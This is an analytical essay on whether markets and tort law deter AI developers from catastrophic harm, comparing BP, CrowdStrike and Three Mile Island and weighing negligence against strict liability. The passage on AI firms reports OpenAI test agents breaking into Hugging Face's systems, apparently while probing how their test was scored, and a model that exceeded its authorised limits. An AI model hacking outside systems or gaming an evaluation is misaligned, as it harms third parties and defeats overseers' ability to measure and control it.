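On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. By the end of June, BP's shares had lost about half their value, or roughly $100 billion. BP's bill for clean-up, compensation and penalties eventually reached about $65 billion before tax, including a settlement of $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states.

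Most of the cost that BP demonstrably bore was legal or went on repairing the damage. The $35 billion difference between the $100 billion fall in its market value and the $65 billion final bill is not a reliable measure of lost business, because investors in June 2010 did not know the final bill and some feared that it would bankrupt the company. The shares recovered part of the fall when the worst fears did not come true.

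BP's reputation suffered for much longer. Compared with a weighted combination of similar firms, it fell by about half and was still that low at the end of 2017. The same kind of comparison shows no statistically significant decline in BP's stock market returns one to seven years after the spill. This second result is limited, because BP paid tens of billions of dollars, and a test that does not detect a cost of that size could also miss lost business. Still, the two results illustrate how people can think badly of a company for years without clearly making it poorer. Much of the oil trade takes place on world markets, where buyers have little reason to care who drilled a particular barrel.

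Researchers disagree about what the spill did to other oil companies. *The BP Oil Spill* documents losses for oil and gas firms operating in American waters, which probably faced stricter regulation and higher expected costs from future disasters. The comparison with similar firms found no such decline, and Patten and Nance's earlier study of the Exxon Valdez spill found that other oil companies gained. This matters for AI because Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, so careful developers would share the loss.

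By contrast, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, hurt its own customers. On 19 July 2024 it distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

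CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% that day and had lost roughly a third of their value within about two weeks. Few customers left, although the studies of fraud and air crashes might suggest that many would. The company reported gross retention of 97%, which is the share of subscription revenue it kept from existing customers before counting any new purchases. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $3.86 billion at the end of July 2024 to $4.24 billion six months later, and the share price regained its earlier level. Business still suffered somewhat, as annual growth slowed from 32% to 23% and CrowdStrike gave customers concessions to keep them.

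Most of the customers harmed by CrowdStrike's failure stayed, probably in part because replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky. They may also have judged that CrowdStrike would be unusually careful after such a public failure.

Legal pressure on CrowdStrike was limited as well. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued the company over losses it estimated at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. A firm can limit its liability to customers this way, but it has no contract with the outsiders it harms.

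### What can be learned from AI firms

Event studies are of little use for OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, because its shares do not trade on an exchange. Outsiders have to rely on reported revenue, occasional private valuations and the company's own decisions. All three are much slower and less precise than a daily share price, and the revenue and valuation figures often come from anonymous sources.

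The most instructive incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) could hack. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to METR to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

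Hugging Face suffered third-party harm, because its losses did not come from anything it had bought from OpenAI. The harm came from an internal use of AI, before any customer could judge a product.

OpenAI's customers do not appear to have left in large numbers. *The Business Times* reported in mid-August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. At the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about this second figure, so it remains unconfirmed. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, but it had not completed a sale at that price.

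A senator opened an inquiry into the breach, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face asked for damages or settled privately. The company also gained a new reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in early September, when the chip maker Nvidia, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face.

Yet OpenAI did slow down. In August it announced a two-week pause in the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. It paused training again in September after further incidents. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

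OpenAI may have acted to protect its reputation before customers had time to leave, as a supporter of market discipline could argue. A skeptic could argue that customers and investors plainly did not mind, and that OpenAI acted because it feared lawsuits and new laws. Its managers and staff may also have been frightened by what their agents had done. Each of these motives would have led to much the same pauses, and OpenAI could have had all of them at once.

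OpenAI's revenue growth also does not show whether the breach reduced its revenue. An event study subtracts the return a firm would have earned anyway, but nobody knows what OpenAI's revenue would have been without the breach. Demand was already rising quickly, and the company began releasing a new flagship model in September, so revenue could have grown by tens of billions of dollars even if the breach reduced it.

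The shelved release is just as hard to interpret. An agent that exceeds its authority endangers both strangers and the business that gives it access to its files and accounts. OpenAI would therefore have had a commercial reason to hold such a model back even if it cared only about its customers.

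## Why one catastrophic AI deployment can escape the market penalty

Share prices after bribery cases and chemical leaks cannot show what customers would do if an AI system killed thousands of strangers, but we can check whether the conditions that the repeat-sale model needs would hold in such a disaster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) raised the problem early, pointing out that a vehicle failure can injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. It adds that even a facial recognition company that wants to prevent misuse may find that safeguards cost more than they bring in, unless it faces liability or regulation.

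### Three meanings of "no repeat market"

The phrase "no repeat market" expresses the worry that a developer has no later sales to lose after a catastrophe. It can mean three different things:

- The victims never buy. This is true of most people hit by the worm, although the developer may still have plenty of satisfied customers.
- The firm does not survive. A developer that the disaster ruins has no later sales to protect, and it loses the same amount whether the worm does $20 billion of damage or $200 billion.
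- Society gets no second trial. After a disaster that killed most people, buyers would have no chance to choose better next time.

Damages can help when the victims are not customers, because a court can still make the developer compensate them. They help much less when the disaster ruins the firm, which then cannot pay in full. If society gets no second chance, no penalty imposed afterward can work. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that courts might stop functioning after a disaster well short of it.

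A developer can face one of these problems without the others. A very large company could pay for a $5 billion accident and stay in business, even if none of the victims were its customers. A small company might close after its coding agent ruined its main clients, even though every victim was a customer. Most events above the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic deployment would leave courts and markets working, so the lack of a second trial matters only for the very worst.

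The threat of bankruptcy may not make AI firms careful enough. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) in which owners lose a firm's future profits as well as its current assets when it goes bankrupt. Owners who mainly fear that an accident will bankrupt them may take more care than is best for society. But owners who mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales take too little, because spending on safety makes that kind of bankruptcy more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, since they lose money quickly and investors may abandon them if they fall behind. Studies have found that firms with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. This fits the model, although tight budgets alone could also explain it.

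### What a customer revolt would buy

Suppose that only customers can penalise the developer in the earlier example, and that it expects to lose $3 billion from customers leaving after a catastrophe. If the victims were all strangers to the customers, perhaps only a tenth as much business would leave, and the developer would lose $0.3 billion. The table gives the developer's expected cost under each safety programme, in millions of dollars.

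| Cost of the revolt | No programme | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 60 | 40 | 65 | 203 | Basic |
| $0.3 billion | 6 | 13 | 51.5 | 200.3 | None |

If the developer stands to lose $3 billion from the revolt, the basic programme is worth buying, because it costs $10 million and lowers the developer's expected loss by $30 million. Upgrading to the advanced programme would cost another $40 million and lower the expected loss by only $15 million more. If the developer stands to lose $0.3 billion, even the basic programme would lower its expected loss by just $3 million, so the developer buys neither.

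The developer is worth $5 billion, so a revolt that cost it $3 billion would destroy 60% of its value. Yet the threat of such a revolt removes only about half as much expected harm as the comprehensive programme would.

It is unknown how many customers would leave over harm to strangers, and a tenth could be too high or too low for a disaster with mass casualties.

### Rare events with unclear causes

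Customers are good at punishing failures they see often. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and some have invented company policies. Businesses hesitate to use them for important work in finance, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Trout therefore expects competition to produce a good deal of work on frequent failures that harm customers, but not on rare catastrophes, because preventing them brings no clear commercial advantage.

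In the example, customers would struggle to reward a safer developer because they would learn almost nothing about which of two developers was safer by comparing their records. About 98 out of 100 developers without a safety programme would never have a catastrophe, compared with about 99 out of 100 with the basic programme.

Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, pleases customers and may also prevent some disasters. Safeguards against criminal misuse are harder to sell and can annoy customers by making a model refuse legitimate requests.

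People also misjudge very small risks. Trout reviews research finding that they tend either to treat tiny probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and that they judge a risk by how easily they remember an example. Managers have the same biases. Older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle such risks better, but AI is a young industry with many start-ups.

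Even after a disaster, customers may not know which company to blame. The worm's author might have used several models, or a modified copy of a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Unclear causes also weaken liability. Trout thinks courts would often be unable to attribute harm that arose from many AI agents interacting to a particular developer. Weil describes a more indirect case, in which a developer publishes information that helps its competitors catch up, and a leading company responds by rushing out a product that causes a disaster. The first developer has increased the risk, but nobody could plausibly sue it.

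### Racing and short horizons

A developer must also consider what its rivals will do while it tests a model. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model may gain a large market share and easier access to capital. A company that moves money and computing power from improving its models to making them safe could lose that position, and it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. The companies might all prefer to slow down together, but each has a reason to press on. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he had been reluctant to pursue AI and humanoid robots until he realised that they were coming with or without him.

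A short delay would be enough to cancel the effect of the $3 billion revolt. The basic programme costs the developer $10 million and saves it $30 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $20 million. If the programme delays the release and a rival takes more than $20 million of profit in the meantime, the developer does better with no programme. A company that makes $1 billion of profit a year earns $20 million in about a week.

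Some evidence suggests that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Trout points to reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also mentions that OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey he cites, 70% of the machine learning experts who responded said safety research should have higher priority. None of this measures how much safety work would be worth its cost, and the survey records opinions rather than spending. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay.

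Trout guesses that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, the AI race is a problem for liability too, because someone who believes that the winner will decide humanity's future may not change course over a possible lawsuit.

Managers also have reason to neglect rare accidents because many will leave their jobs before one happens. Trout quotes John Downer, whose book *Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that short terms in office and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold managers responsible for preventing such events.

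Suppose the risk in the example is spread evenly over ten years and a manager expects to leave after three. The basic programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point in total, but by only 0.3 points during those three years. With $3 billion at stake, the manager sees a benefit of $9 million, which is less than the programme's $10 million cost. Shareholders could correct this by paying more for a company whose managers had reduced later risks, but they would have to be able to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

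### Three Mile Island and the reputation of an industry

One company's accident can also hurt its rivals' business, which gives them a reason to care about its safety. The best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors malfunctioned, and over 100,000 people fled the area. According to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an account on the engineering history site ETHW, the plant contained most of the radiation, and what escaped had negligible effects on health. The accident mainly damaged public confidence in nuclear power.

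The accident threatened the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, with bankruptcy, but other companies paid for it too. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982) put the cost of the necessary safety modifications at about $50 million per nuclear plant. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), Bowen, Castanias and Daley noted that in the following years companies cancelled several proposed plants, while regulators tightened safety rules and took longer to certify new reactors. In *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (1986), Barrett, Heuson and Kolb studied the extra return that investors demand for holding a company's bonds instead of safer ones, and found an effect across the electricity industry that did not depend on whether a company generated nuclear power.

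Other research suggests a smaller effect. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found no significant change in how strongly the shares of nuclear utilities moved with the market, and concluded that a nuclear accident mainly concerns the firm that has it. Other utilities' share prices could still have fallen suddenly without any change in how closely they followed the market afterwards. Investors also seem to have distinguished between companies. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* found that utilities that relied more on nuclear power and were already in trouble with the regulator lost more than others. A good safety record may therefore have partly protected a utility.

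Trout expects an AI disaster to hurt careful and careless developers alike, which would give them a reason to police one another. But each would also be tempted to free-ride, benefiting from the others' precautions without paying for its own. Suppose a catastrophe at any one of five developers would cost each of them $3 billion in lost business. A developer acting alone would count only its own $3 billion loss and buy the basic programme. If the five decided together, they would count all $15 billion and buy the advanced programme, which halves the remaining risk.

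American nuclear companies did learn to act together, but only after the accident, when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and grades operators. It relies mostly on peer pressure, though it once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the regulator could withdraw a company's licence, and the threat of stricter rules probably helped keep companies in line, so INPO's success is weak evidence that a shared reputation is enough by itself.

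A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing information about both companies began to come out. Trout writes that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

AI developers have an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. He adds that developers would need to check one another even if none of them cared about profit. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases the model is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of developers grows.

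### Customers, partners and staff who look ahead

Supporters of market discipline can point to pressures that act before a disaster. Large businesses, cloud companies, lenders and staff can all look into a developer's safety before they commit. Developers also sell many products, so an accident with one can reduce sales of the others. If these pressures are strong, they may give a developer good reason to be careful.

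Trout reports that developers practically have to carry general liability and cyber insurance before big companies will buy from them. Several insurers, including his employer, now offer policies designed for AI products, and he thinks insurers' assessments can help buyers judge quality. So far, these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents that affect customers.

Contracts might extend this pressure to some outsiders. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter about AI policy, argues that contracts can deal with some kinds of third-party harm and that safety advocates are wrong to deny it. This is plausible when the victims do business with one of the developer's customers. For example, a hospital could require its software supplier to use only well-tested models, and the supplier could demand the same of the developer. But many owners of computers that the worm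 damaged would have no such connection to the developer. The commenter also acknowledges that Ball's post treats catastrophic harms separately.

Cloud companies that work closely with developers have much better information than ordinary customers, but it is less clear whether they use it to insist on caution. Ramakrishnan describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before Google's Gemini. One complaint adds that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. A court may reject these allegations, but if they are true, a partner with inside knowledge and a lot to lose still accepted the faster release. Microsoft also stood to gain from a successful launch, as partners usually do.

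Lenders should be more cautious than shareholders, because they receive no more than the agreed interest when a risky release succeeds. But a lender can lose only what it has lent, which may be a tiny part of the harm to the public. Utilities' borrowing costs also rose after the Three Mile Island accident, so lenders had apparently not allowed for the full risk beforehand.

Employees have considerable power over AI developers, partly because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He soon returned. However, it is uncertain how many employees would make the same threat over a risk to strangers. Those who own shares also have a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly.

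Market discipline looks most promising for the largest companies. A company worth $2 trillion that expected a catastrophe to cost it 2% of its value would stand to lose $40 billion, which is enough to make the comprehensive programme worthwhile without any threat of damages. The company would also probably survive, so it would have future sales to protect. Alphabet and Microsoft are large enough for this argument to apply.

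But it depends on whether people who buy advertising or office software would leave because an AI model had hurt someone else. In the British study of financial misconduct, losses of roughly that size followed harm to customers or investors but not harm to outsiders. Also, with $40 billion at stake, the comprehensive programme is only $10 million better for the company than the advanced one, so even a brief delay could change its choice.

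## What liability adds, and whether it should depend on fault

The owners of the computers that the worm disabled are not the developer's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, but they can sue. How much this adds to market discipline depends on how much they could win and how likely they are to win it, both of which are uncertain under current American law. Legal scholars also disagree about whether victims should have to prove that the developer was careless.

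### What a lawsuit can reach

A firm that is about to close has no future sales to protect, but it may still own cash, data centres and shares in other companies, which a court can order it to give up. In the earlier example of a firm in its last year of business, making the product carelessly saved $20 a unit. If each careless unit also exposed the firm to $25 of expected damages, the firm would do better to stay careful.

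Damages also depend on what the victims lost, whether or not customers care about those losses. Suppose again that a coding agent's bug costs a platform $50 million and the platform's users $5 billion. The platform's threat to switch developers mainly reflects its own loss, but a court could in principle award damages for both. Damages don't match harm exactly, though. In most American states, damages for a death mainly compensate surviving relatives and put little value on the lost life itself. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers changing what courts can award when people die.

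Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, sees the core problem as developers creating risks that other people bear. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Governments can do this for greenhouse gases with a tax, because the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, while tracing a particular flood to a particular factory is extremely difficult. With AI, by contrast, Weil thinks nobody can say precisely how much risk a developer's decision adds, but investigators will often be able to trace a disaster to a particular system. Such tracing is more plausible for a model on the developer's own servers, which can record how people use it, than for a copy that someone has downloaded.

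The developer in the safety-programme example would buy no programme if harm to strangers cost it only $0.3 billion in lost business. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion, and after a $200 billion catastrophe the victims either win everything it has left or get nothing.

| Victims' chance of winning | Amount at stake | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.3 billion | None |
| 10% | $5.3 billion | Basic |
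| 50% | $25.2 billion | Advanced |
| 80% | $40.1 billion | Comprehensive |

Even a 2% chance of losing in court would make the basic programme worthwhile for the developer, but the chance has to reach about 75% before the developer buys the comprehensive one. The table is based on the assumption that the victims are equally likely to win however careful the developer was. Each obstacle in a lawsuit therefore reduces safety beforehand as well as compensation afterwards.

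### Who can claim, and for which losses

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To win, victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by acting unreasonably, and that the breach caused a loss that courts compensate.

Families of patients who died because a hospital's computers failed would have little trouble establishing a duty of care, because the harm was physical and foreseeable. A company that could not ship its goods through a closed port would have a much weaker claim, because it suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to its people or property. Courts recognise a duty to avoid such losses only in narrow circumstances. The port itself might have a stronger claim than the company, because the worm attacked its own machines, but a court might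 have to decide whether a computer counts as damaged if reinstalling its software makes it work again.

A large part of the $200 billion, and most of the $5 billion that the platform's users lost to the coding agent's bug, could therefore fall outside negligence law. The people who bear these losses are the outsiders whom market discipline already protects least, and liability can protect them only against losses that courts will compensate.

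Ramakrishnan describes a similar gap for individuals. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, existing negligence law gives the consumer no claim against anyone. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would help people whose systems were hacked by an agent acting by itself. Whether it would help the worm's victims is less clear, because a person committed that crime.

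### When a criminal does the damage

Someone in the AI industry might say that the criminal who wrote the worm should pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan reports that some in the industry seem to want no liability for misuse. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, has argued that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the general-purpose models underneath them.

Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption from liability indefensible. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because such a crime was likely. The Florida Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) to recognise a duty to guard against someone stealing anthrax and killing people with it. A developer that skipped its misuse checks is in a comparable position if releasing the worm is the kind of crime those checks were meant to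 prevent.

Courts do not extend this reasoning to every useful thing a criminal might buy. They have ruled, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan thinks it highly implausible that a developer should pay simply because it released a model that taught programming so well that a beginner could rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The worm's victims would have to persuade a judge that their case is closer to the anthrax than to the programming lessons, and there is no settled rule for deciding which comparison is right.

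### Showing that the developer was careless

The victims would then have to show what a reasonable developer would have done, and company safety policies may help them do so. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is common. A developer therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors had been equally careless.

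Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI are still forming. Weil wrote *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) in reply. Frazier's observation is a better objection to negligence than to liability in general, because a jury applying strict liability would not need to know the industry's norms.

Ramakrishnan thinks other scholars probably overstate the risk that courts will be confused by the workings of systems that nobody fully understands. In cases about cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell and the overall accident rate. They also decide cases about human error without a theory of how the brain produced it. In the worm case, a jury could look at which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and who decided to go ahead.

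But collecting this evidence is expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine, under which a plainly flawed act by a model would count as evidence that its developer had been careless. Courts already allow such inferences in other areas under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the milder version, a jury could find for the victim based on the malfunction alone. In the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as an act that would be a crime if a person did it, a breach of what society clearly expects, or something the developer specifically meant the model not to do.

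The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably meet the first definition. The worm fits less easily, because the model did what its user wanted. Its victims might argue that the developer had meant the model to refuse, but a determined criminal can defeat even a careful developer's safeguards.

The cost of proof should also matter less after a catastrophe than after a small accident. Someone who has lost $50,000 may be unable to afford expert witnesses, but victims who have together lost $200 billion can share the expense, and many lawyers would want the case. Weil's argument from the difficulty of proof is strongest where victims could not identify a precaution the developer should have taken, however much they spent.

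### Linking the carelessness to the harm

The victims must prove two causal links. The first is that the criminal used this developer's model and could not have written the worm without it. The second is that the harm would not have happened if the developer had been careful. Suppose the victims prove that the developer should have tested the model for another month. The developer can answer that the extra tests would have found nothing, so it would have released the same model anyway. Weil argues that the second link will often be hard to prove, because AI models are so opaque.

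Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when strict proof would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. When a manufacturer gives no warning, for example, courts may presume that the injured person would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

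A more extreme case is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A crew member fell overboard, and nobody had seen him for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing. The captain did not try to rescue him. It was doubtful that a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages.

These cases show that the second link is a smaller obstacle than Weil suggests, though judges have discretion over when to relax it. They are most generous to victims who have strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks evidence of fault would still matter under strict liability when causation was unclear. Judges might take it into account without saying so, or might dismiss more cases for lack of proof. He admits the second possibility is speculative.

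The first link can be harder to prove, especially if the developer has published the model's weights, because nobody then keeps a record of what each user does with it. Suppose publication doubles the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, but lowers the victims' chance of proving which model the criminal used from 80% to 20%. Under strict liability, the developer's chance of having to pay falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, so it gains by choosing the more dangerous kind of release. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence the developer also has to consider that a court may find that choice unreasonable. But a court could do so only if the victims had identified the model. If publication raised the risk by a larger factor than it reduced the chance of proof, strict liability would discourage it too.

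### Harm from a model that the company keeps to itself

Product liability sometimes lets victims recover without proof of fault, but American courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to a settlement, which ended the case before any appeals court reviewed the ruling.

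Even if other courts agree, product liability covers only harm from products that a company sells or otherwise distributes. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can create danger without distributing a model in this sense, such as by storing the weights so insecurely that an employee steals them, losing them on the way to a government laboratory, or using the model for its own research. Publishing the weights without a commercial motive would almost certainly fall outside product liability as well.

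The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, so a product liability claim would probably fail. Negligence law applies to internal use, as it does to any activity that foreseeably endangers people. But the limit on recovery for pure economic loss might still block a negligence claim by a company in Hugging Face's position if its only losses were the costs of investigating the attack and securing its systems.

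The Legal Priorities Project recommended strict liability for part of this gap, the malicious use of stolen models and published weights, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### The case for liability without fault

Weil wants to apply strict liability more widely. His central argument, in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes), is that some failures will come from behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent. In such a case there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". Under a fault-based rule, a developer that had done everything known to be useful would then owe nothing, however dangerous it was to release the model.

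Weil also thinks strict liability would encourage safety research. Negligence law requires developers only to follow well-established safety practices, but under strict liability they would pay for any harm they cause, so they would gain from discovering better practices. A court could in theory find a developer negligent for not doing research, but victims would need to show that the research would have found a way to prevent the harm in time. Weil also expects strict liability to be easier to apply, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. He would rather legislatures announce the rule in advance than wait for judges to adopt it, since developers will be more careful only if they expect to pay.

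Courts could reach the same rule through the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and handling nuclear waste, which remain dangerous whatever precautions people take. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) bases a similar argument on the developers' admission that they do not know what their technology can do.

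The most recent version of the *Restatement* requires a highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it excludes activities in common usage. Weil writes that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage because they need so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan sees more obstacles. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them, as with guns. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that open Chinese models would match his company's hacking abilities within a year and a half. Training such models might stay rare even if using them became common, and a court would have to decide which activity counts.

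A rule limited to dangerous capabilities would also have to define which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack infrastructure by itself with one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software and one that finds them only in simple software. They differ mainly in how much risk they create and how good a reason the developer needs to release them. A court deciding which of them is abnormally dangerous would have to make much the same judgement as in a negligence case. This weakens Weil's claim that strict liability is easier to apply, although a legislature could avoid part of the problem by listing the capabilities itself.

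### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The victim did not have to identify a safer way of making it. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

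Courts do not examine every decision about how much of an activity to do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver taking a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the choice negligent, because society accepts that people drive as much as they like. Ramakrishnan doubts that society is as accepting of a company releasing a model it cannot control. California jurors also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of care and activity levels.

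He looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and he found none. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Developers seem to expect juries to dislike the first defence. But few such lawsuits exist so far, and they concern harm to individuals.

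Ramakrishnan has shown that negligence liability can apply to a decision to release, so Weil is wrong if he means that it never can. But Ramakrishnan has not shown how often it would. In *Bolton v. Stone* the injured woman lost because the chance of a ball hitting anyone on the road was so small. In *Lance v. Wyeth* the maker allegedly knew or should have known that its drug was too dangerous. A jury judging an AI release may face a risk that experts put anywhere between one in ten and one in ten thousand. The commentary to the *Restatement* also allows judges to refuse claims that merely making a product was negligent.

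Juries are even less likely to examine smaller choices about activity, such as how many experimental models a developer trains, how many agents it runs at once and how long it leaves them running. Each choice may add a little risk, like the truck driver's longer route. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to consider that risk every time, while negligence mostly would not. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for these everyday decisions than for the release of a model that many people had warned about.

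### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, although the developer cannot charge for all the good they do. A model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases may be worth far more to patients and their families than its maker earns from it. If the maker also had to pay whenever a sensible diagnosis turned out to be wrong, it might not offer the model. He thinks lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the market in this way.

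In the earlier example, a release with the comprehensive programme costs $200 million in safety work and leaves $200 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer would earn $300 million from the release before these costs, and could pay any damages in full. The table shows what the developer would do under different rules, both if other people gained nothing from the release and if they gained $250 million that the developer could not charge for.

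| Rule | Others gain nothing | Others gain $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, courts examine only the precautions | Releases | Releases |
| Negligence, courts also examine the decision to release | Does not release | Releases |
| Strict liability | Does not release | Does not release |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the others' gain | Does not release | Releases |
| Best for society | Does not release | Releases |

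The first rule permits a harmful release, as Weil fears, and plain strict liability prevents a useful one, as Ramakrishnan fears. Two of the rules get both cases right, but both require someone to estimate the benefit to outsiders. Under negligence, a jury would have to estimate it after a disaster, when the harm is much easier to see than the benefit. With a subsidy, a government would have to estimate it beforehand.

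Weil prefers the subsidy. He argues that letting developers impose risks on others also subsidizes AI but targets that subsidy poorly, while grants, tax credits and prizes can go to the kinds of AI development that help people most. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such support. Shavell likewise recommends combining strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders.

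Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy for developing or releasing models would not affect the many smaller decisions about what a model will do. Suppose a model receives requests for computer code that most people would use innocently but a few would use to attack someone. The developer earns $2 million a year by answering them, other people gain a further $30 million, and misuse causes $10 million of expected harm. Society gains $22 million on balance if the model answers, but under strict liability the developer loses $8 million, so it makes the model refuse. A general grant of $100 million would not change this, because the developer would receive it either way. The government would have to pay the developer at least $8 million for answering these requests, and then do the same for dosage questions, medical advice and thousands of other uses. No legislature is likely to create such a scheme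 soon, and Ramakrishnan doubts that officials would have the expertise to run it.

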